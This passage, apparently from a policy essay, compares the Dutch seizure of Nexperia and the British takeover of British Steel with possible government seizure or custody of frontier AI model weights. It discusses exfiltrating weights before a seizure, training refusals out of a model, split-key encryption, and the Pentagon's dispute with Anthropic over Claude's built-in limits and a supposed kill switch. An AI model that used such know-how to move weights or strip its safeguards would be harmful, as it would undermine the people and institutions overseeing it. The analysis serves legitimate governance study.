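| October 7 | The court confirms the suspension and puts the shares under an administrator |
| October 12 | The Dutch government makes its order public |
| October 26 | Nexperia stops sending wafers to its Chinese factory |
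| Early November | China begins to allow exports again |
| November 19 | Karremans suspends his order |

The United States also had a part in this. Wingtech was already on an American trade blacklist, and on September 29 the Commerce Department extended it to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. According to papers in the Amsterdam case, American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

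### The factory in Dongguan

Nexperia made most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but carmakers can't use wafers until they have been cut into chips, packaged and tested. Much of that work took place at a factory in Dongguan, in southern China. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from there before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

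On October 4, China's Commerce Ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese company and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts made in China. Later that month, the Chinese company told its employees to follow its own managers and said they could refuse outside instructions those managers had not approved. Nexperia's headquarters responded by stopping wafer shipments to the Chinese factory, which it said had not paid as agreed.

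The chips cost very little, but a modern car contains hundreds of them, and carmakers need time to approve substitutes. In late October Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. Volkswagen and other European manufacturers warned that they might run out of chips.

The shortage eased because China, under a trade deal with the United States, allowed Nexperia's Chinese plants to resume exports, as IO+'s *Chips shortage averted* reported. On November 19 Karremans suspended his order. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government called the Chinese measures a show of goodwill and the suspension a constructive step in return.

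The order may have kept Zhang from moving more equipment and know-how out of Europe, but it failed in its other aim, keeping chips available. Supply broke down within weeks. Karremans could cancel a decision made in Nijmegen, but neither he nor the court could make anyone in Dongguan ship chips.

### A company split in two

Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025) describes the suspension of the order, but Wingtech did not get Nexperia back. The court's measures did not depend on the minister's order, and in February 2026 the judges kept them in place and ordered a full investigation of the company's management. In July the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to encourage the two sides to settle, according to Wang's *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (2026).

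Wingtech sued Nexperia and others in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) for helping carry out the Dutch measures (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). A court in Dongguan froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle*, 2026). In November Nexperia began a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam against Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese companies, accusing them of building a rival supply chain. Wingtech denies the allegations (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

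Nexperia's Chinese operation has become less dependent on Europe. Its head told Yicai that it began looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025 and that the Dongguan factory had resumed work. He had an interest in sounding confident, but Nexperia's lawsuit also concerns this separate supply chain. Headquarters cannot get proper accounts from its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

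Nexperia has in practice been divided for a year. The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese business from the rest, but they deny planning to divide the company.

### What carries over to AI

A legislature could pass a law like Britain's steel Act for data centers. It would help a government that wanted to run a model, because officials could enter the building, act in the company's name and demand help from anyone with dealings there. That could include a cloud provider's engineers and the employees who hold the keys, if they were in the country. The law would be much less useful for forcing changes to the model. The British Act only lets ministers keep existing equipment in safe use, so a government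 that wanted to order retraining would need a law with broader wording.

The government would also have to pass the law before the company sent its model's weights abroad. Jingye could cut off the raw materials its furnaces needed, but it could not take the furnaces to China. An AI company that heard on a Friday that Parliament would meet on Saturday could send a copy of its weights abroad overnight, unless its data center limited how fast data could leave. It could also delete the weights. Steelworkers stopped Jingye's executives at the gates, but they could not have stopped someone logging in from another country. The government commissioned a review of British Steel's computer security in May, weeks after taking control, which would be far too late at an AI company.

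Secrecy would help a government seize an AI model, and the Dutch government kept its Nexperia order quiet for 12 days. A minister can keep an order secret only by using a power he already has, because a parliament can hardly debate a bill without warning the company. An emergency statute is therefore better suited to keeping a plant open when its staff are willing than to taking model weights from an unwilling owner.

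Nexperia's experience also applies differently to AI because model weights can be copied. Its Dutch headquarters needed the Dongguan factory to finish its wafers. A full copy of a model's weights is already usable, so a government with the means to run it at home could do without the company's foreign sites. But a government that seized an AI company might be unable to stop a foreign data center from running the model, whereas Karremans's difficulty was that he could not make a foreign factory deliver.

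Google DeepMind is the frontier developer most like Nexperia. Its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, but its owner is American and Google runs most of its data centers outside Britain. A British law could put officials in the London offices within days. If the weights and the people controlling access to them were in the United States, those officials might not obtain a model they could run, and the United States could retaliate as China did over Nexperia.

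An American president taking over an American developer would face less of that, because the company, its main owners and most of its machines would be under one government. But both European governments were acting against foreign owners with few political allies in Britain or the Netherlands, although McDougall insisted that Jingye's nationality played no part in the decision. British Steel was also failing, and its workers wanted the government to step in. The leading American AI companies have powerful domestic investors, and many of their employees own shares that a seizure could make worthless.

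Even American developers are expanding abroad. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a large data center in Abu Dhabi. If a US president seized the company, officials could order its staff to shut down any copy of a model running there, but this would work only if the staff could do it remotely and the local authorities did not tell the operator to keep the machines on.

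## What physical custody of a model adds to legal authority

In 2025 the Dutch economics minister could block decisions at Nexperia's headquarters but could not make its factory in southern China ship chips. A government with a valid order against an AI company could similarly have a right to a model but no way to run it. With physical custody, the government would already have much of what it needs to run the model before any dispute began.

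### What a government needs to run a model

To run a frontier model without its developer's help, a government needs six things.

| What it needs | Purpose | Can an order obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They are the model itself | Yes, if officials find a copy and its holder obeys |
| Keys | Decrypting the weights and logging in to the machines | Only if the few people who hold them cooperate |
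| Computers | Supplying enough chips, power and cooling | Yes, but moving or replacing them is slow |
| Serving software | Spreading the model over many chips and answering requests | Yes, but it may fit only one kind of chip |
| Current documentation | Explaining how the parts fit together | Only what the staff have written down |
| Skilled staff | Fixing faults and adapting the system | No, because people can resign |

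Government orders work best on objects and files. jhallard, a former frontier-lab engineer, thinks a government could repurpose an existing data center within weeks if the recipient knew how to operate it. New chips would take months or years to arrive. A government could transfer datasets, weights and training routines much faster than machines, but outsiders would find them harder to use. He writes that a rival lab would immediately know how to use extra chips but might struggle with improvements that depend on another company's model design. Much of the most valuable knowledge is in people's heads, and officials cannot seize it.

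His evidence for this is mostly about building new models. By his account, experiments at the labs sometimes succeed for reasons nobody there can explain, and an ordinary training run can go so badly that staff have to analyze it in detail to find out why. The labs also use customers' requests and complaints as training data for the next model, and a government running a model at a closed site would lose most of that data. A government that seized a lab's files might therefore have a working model but be unable to build its successor.

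Running an existing model takes far less skill than developing a new one. Many organizations run open-weight models, which anyone can download, without help from the developer's staff. The developers of those models also publish instructions and use common software. A secretive company might do neither, which would make a seized model harder to start up, but governments can hire engineers competent enough to handle that.

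Labs may depend less on their scientists as they automate research, according to jhallard, who credits the point to Herbie Bradley but admits that the last 50 people in the building may be irreplaceable. A government with custody of a frontier model could also use the model to adapt its serving software to government machines, since frontier models are good at writing software. Staff at xAI reportedly wrote code with Claude until Anthropic cut them off, but Anthropic could not cut off a government that ran its own copy.

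How long a captured model stays useful depends on the task. jhallard estimates that a model loses its lead within a quarter. That matters a great deal for cyberwarfare, where a small advantage in intelligence can compound quickly. He accepts that for other military work, reliability matters more than being at the frontier.

### Four ways to protect a model

Security partnerships range from advice to government ownership of the site. The table shows how four arrangements usually divide powers, though a contract could change any of them.

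| Arrangement | Who can copy the weights | Who can shut the other side out | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The company | The company | The company |
| Vetted staff and government monitoring | The company, while officials watch | The company, though officials can bar individual employees | The company |
| Company-run site that the government accredits | The company, perhaps with official approval for each transfer | The company controls the doors, but the government can withdraw clearances and accreditation | The company directly; the government can end classified work there |
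| Government-owned site | The government | The government | The government, for the copy on its site |

Advice, vetting and monitoring don't let officials copy anything. But officials who monitored a company would learn which employees hold the keys and how the alarms work, and that knowledge would help in a later seizure. The government could also pressure a company by refusing clearances to its key employees.

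An accredited site would look much like the isolated data centers that Amazon has run for American intelligence agencies since 2014. The company owns the machines and employs the people, and the government decides whether the site is secure enough for classified work. Withdrawing accreditation would stop that work but would not by itself make the company delete its model or stop running it elsewhere.

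Officials can replace the company that runs a government-owned site without replacing its equipment or staff. The US government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and hires contractors to run it. It changed contractors in 2006 and 2018, and most of the staff stayed on. An AI project run this way would partly solve the problem of retaining know-how, because researchers could keep their jobs, colleagues and machines when their employer lost the contract. They could still resign, and AI researchers have better outside offers than most weapons designers.

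Los Alamos National Laboratory took a step toward physical custody of a model in January 2025, when OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, for scientists working on energy and nuclear security. OpenAI kept its own copies and went on selling its models to other customers, so the agreement gave the government no power to shut the company out of its own technology.

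The choice among these arrangements depends partly on how much security a company needs. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of protection. A developer at the highest level could probably withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. RAND assumes such an operation would have the equivalent of about a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND did not think any developer could reach that level at the time, and expected that reaching it would require help from national-security agencies.

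The measures RAND recommends at that level would change how a lab works. Researchers would train and study models on networks with no connection to the outside world. Special hardware would let people use a model without exposing its weights. The lab would also physically limit how fast data could leave the machines that hold the weights. If a model's weights filled one terabyte and the outgoing line carried one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to send them out.

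A company could do all this in its own building. A state can share intelligence about the attackers, check employees' backgrounds, and have its hackers test the company's defenses, all without owning the site. RAND's work therefore supports the need for government help, but it does not establish that the government must have physical custody of the model.

Strong protection of the weights would still weaken the company's position in a dispute with its own government. A network connection slow enough to stop a Chinese spy from stealing the weights would also stop an executive from sending them abroad the night before a seizure. If the company had followed RAND's advice to keep only a few copies in a few closely guarded places, officials would have fewer places to search. The government would have these advantages even if the company ran the site.

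### Claude on classified military networks

The Pentagon's use of Claude is the closest real case of a government holding a company's frontier model. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, on platforms owned by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and had no further part in running it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the following division of powers undisputed or unrebutted.

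| Action | Anthropic | The Pentagon and its contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new version | Yes | No |
| Test a version and approve it for use | No, though it responds to feedback | Yes |
| See what users ask | No | Yes |
| Alter a running model | No | They can replace it with another version |
| Shut down a running model | No | Yes |

To change a model like Claude, Anthropic has to train a new version, because engineers cannot patch it like ordinary software. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test the new version before it replaces the old one. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitor could not block anything.

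Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance were contractual, and it could not see whether the Pentagon followed them. If the Pentagon had been willing to break the contract, it could have tried the forbidden uses in secret, and only Claude's refusals would have stopped it. Instead, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop the limits. Like the British ministers at Scunthorpe, he wanted legal permission for something he might have managed without it. Part of the reason may be that lawyers at contractors and cloud companies would make those companies hesitate to help break an agreement.

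The government changed its account of Anthropic's remaining power over Claude as the lawsuits went on. In a March filing, it warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Under Secretary Emil Michael swore on March 17 that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it could not reach a deployed model, Michael wrote only about the risk of new versions.

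In the Washington case, Michael submitted another declaration listing ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replied that the company had no back door or remote kill switch, and that its engineers could work on a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision. The company said it had also offered contract language giving up any veto over operations.

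The kill switch hardly mattered by the May hearing, where Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued that Anthropic might well announce new limits.

Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) describes the July hearing in California, where another government lawyer, James Harlow, gave the fullest version of this argument. Soldiers can take a rifle apart to check that it meets their specifications, he said, but nobody can inspect a frontier model that way. He added that the Pentagon needs the latest models, and that each new one gives Anthropic another chance to add a restriction without disclosing it. Judge Rita Lin asked whether a shipment of drones would be any different,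 since their maker could hide something in the software. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that everything Harlow had said about opaque models was true of all frontier developers.

Mongan's point is right, and it makes the case more useful as evidence about custody. Any government that holds a company's model on its own networks will depend on that company for the next one. In September, Katsas relied on this kind of dependence when he upheld one of the Pentagon's designations. He wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The government's favorite example was weak. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

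The Pentagon could run Claude, monitor it and remove it, but it did not have full physical custody as this debate uses the term. Partners ran the platforms, and a license to use a model is different from permission to copy or retrain it. With complete access to the weights, the Pentagon's own engineers could have tried to train the refusals away. Researchers have often done this to open-weight models with a modest amount of extra training, although the resulting models can be less reliable than the originals. An order to retrain Claude was the demand for which the government had the weakest legal case in February, but a government with the weights and people able to train them might not need such an order.

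The Pentagon needed months to move its work from Claude to other models, even with substitutes available. On March 5 its chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1. In July, Harlow told Lin that the removal would be finished by September 30. The government had publicly said that several substitute suppliers were already on its classified networks, as the law firm Jones Walker pointed out before the May hearing.

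During those months Anthropic could not have withdrawn Claude from the classified networks. If the Pentagon had been using Claude over the internet, on computers that Anthropic controlled, Anthropic could have ended the service within minutes and argued afterward about whether it had the right to. An outside company also cannot check that a customer has deleted every copy on a secret network. The risk that the Pentagon would keep a copy of Claude Gov is small because it was leaving for other models, but an official would have good reason to keep a copy of a model that only one company could make.

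### Who has to sue

A government that does not have a model's weights starts by ordering the company to hand them over. The company can keep the weights while it asks a court to suspend the order. The threat of prison makes open defiance unlikely, but officials cannot use the model until the company hands it over, and if the company wins in court before then, they never get it.

A government with custody of a model can cancel the employees' passes, change the passwords and keep the machines running. It can do this on a Friday night without saying what legal authority it claims. The company then has to find out what happened, sue, and persuade a judge to order the government to return what it took. Early in a case, judges are usually more reluctant to order a return than to preserve the status quo, as the steel companies found in 1952.

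An owner's position can deteriorate badly while the government holds the property, even if the owner later wins in court. During the Civil War, the Union army occupied the Arlington estate of Robert E. Lee's family, and the government bought it at a disputed tax sale in 1864. Lee's son won it back 18 years later in *United States v. Lee* (1882), which established that a court can order officials to give up property they hold unlawfully. By then, the government had buried thousands of soldiers there. Lee's son sold the estate to the government for $150,000 the next year because he could do little else with a military cemetery.

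Other rules would push an AI company toward accepting money. If the government infringes a copyright or patent, federal law lets the owner seek compensation but not a court order to stop the infringement. Contract claims against the government also usually end in payment. A company might do better by relying on trade secrets. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), the D.C. Circuit let a company ask a judge to stop the Coast Guard from releasing its technical data, even though the two had a contract. But stopping officials from publishing a secret is easier than making them forget it or proving that they have deleted a file.

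Secrecy could prevent a court from hearing the case. *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) grew out of the Navy's cancellation of a stealth aircraft. The contractors said the government had withheld information they needed to do the work, but the courts could not examine this defense without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they stood, so the contractors kept about $1.35 billion that the government wanted back. If a dispute over a model on a classified site ended the same way, the government would keep possession of the model.

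Custody matters much less in a dispute over stopping a model. Lutnick's export-control letter put the burden on Anthropic even though he controlled none of its machines. Custody would mostly have helped him stop uses that the letter did not restrict, such as research by Anthropic's American employees.

### Contracts, split keys and outside witnesses

A company might try to accept government protection while limiting custody in the agreement. Standard military contracts already distinguish between using software, copying it and changing it. A company that sells the Pentagon a commercial product generally gives it only the license that other customers get. If the Pentagon pays for all the development, it usually receives the right to copy and modify the software for any purpose. An AI company that let the government finance its next model could therefore give it the right to copy and modify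 the weights before they had discussed custody.

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes a strategy guide on acquiring rights in military AI systems that the Pentagon published in August 2025. Within five months the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, and the article concludes from this that the department's strategy was conflicted.

A contract alone is a weak limit on a government that has the machines, because breaking it mostly costs money. A stronger limit would be for the company to encrypt the weights and split the key so that both sides must take part in decrypting them. Officials who locked the company out would then be unable to read the weights.

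Split keys protect the weights less once the model is running, because the chips have to work with decrypted weights and someone who controls the building can open the machines. Some chips keep data encrypted in memory to guard against this, but their makers generally don't guarantee protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. Split keys would therefore slow down a state with good engineers and leave evidence of what it had done, but they might not stop it.

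Governments also have a reason to refuse split-key arrangements. If every restart needs the company's half of the key, the company has the kind of veto that the Pentagon objected to throughout 2026. Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive in February that the department's other suppliers would never have a veto over it. A compromise might let the government run an approved model by itself but require both sides to approve copying, retraining or moving it. That would protect the military from a sudden shutdown and leave the company some say over what happens to its weights.

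Outside witnesses could make the compromise easier to enforce. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several for a government-run AGI project. Congress would empower a board of technical experts to approve or reject the training of new models. An internal audit team would check how the project managed its risks. An employee with a safety objection could have a representative argue the case, so that managers would not know who had complained. She also proposes that the project plan how to respond if insiders try to seize power.

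These people would all need security clearances, which the government grants and can take away. A board with statutory powers would therefore be more useful than an auditor whom the project's own leaders can dismiss. Even with a good board, the security that keeps out spies would make it easier to hide surveillance of political opponents or a coup attempt of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and reporters, rival companies and most members of Congress would not be able to see this on a closed site either.

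A company could also insist on keeping a full copy of the weights somewhere the government did not control, so that officials could not shut it out of its own model. This would make the weights less secure, because a spy would have two places to attack.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to show how custody could change a government's chance of getting control, and readers can substitute their own. Suppose officials have already decided to act. They succeed if their order survives long enough to matter, the people they need cooperate, and the result works while it is still useful. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of these three steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded.

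| Aim | Order stands | People cooperate | Works in time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating control without custody | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Operating control with custody | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Stopping a model without custody | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Stopping a model with custody | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The figure of 0.6 for an order to hand over weights is arguably high, since no seizure law still in force clearly covers them. With custody it rises to 0.8, because the company has agreed to let the government in and judges hesitate to reverse what has already been done. Cooperation also rises because officials no longer need the company to hand anything over, though they still need engineers. Custody changes timing the most, because the government can use a working system the same day instead of having to win a lawsuit and then build one,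 by which time the model may have lost its lead.

On these assumptions, custody adds 40 percentage points to the chance of operating control. Without custody, improving any one figure would not close that gap. Even if the law were certain and everyone cooperated, the chance would be only 0.50, because the model would arrive too late half the time. Raising the timing figure to 0.9 would bring the total to 0.38. If cooperation also rose to 0.85, the total would be 0.46, and the remaining 15-point gap would be due entirely to the weaker legal position. To erase the gap, the government would need something like a clear statute passed in advance, a rehearsed handover and a site ready to receive the model, which together would be close to a security partnership.

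The gap is easier to close by lowering the chance of cooperation with custody. If split keys cut that chance to 0.29, the government's overall chance would be 0.21, the same as without custody. A mass resignation would hurt the government in both cases. If it halved both cooperation figures, the government's overall chance would be about 0.31 with custody and 0.11 without. Custody would still nearly triple that chance, but it would add only 20 percentage points.

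If officials were content with an older model, timing would hardly matter. Setting both timing figures to 1 gives 0.42 without custody and 0.68 with it, a gap of 26 points. The gap widens if officials with custody can finish copying the weights before a judge rules, because they then don't need their order to survive in court. Setting the figure for the order's survival to 1 raises the chance with custody to 0.77. The example also leaves out whether officials would attempt a takeover. If custody made one look easy, they might attempt it when they would otherwise have held back, and the partnership would add more control than the table suggests.

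Custody raises the chance of stopping a model by only 10 percentage points. If the government's legal authority to issue a ban were certain, the chance without custody would rise from 0.81 to 0.90, within about a point of the figure with custody. A clear licensing law for frontier models, a much smaller step than taking custody, would come close to providing that certainty. The estimate of 0.95 for the developer's cooperation may be too low for a large American company, given how quickly Anthropic obeyed an order whose legality it had good reason to doubt. The estimate would be too high for a developer that had copies of its model running in several countries and a government willing to shelter it in one of them.
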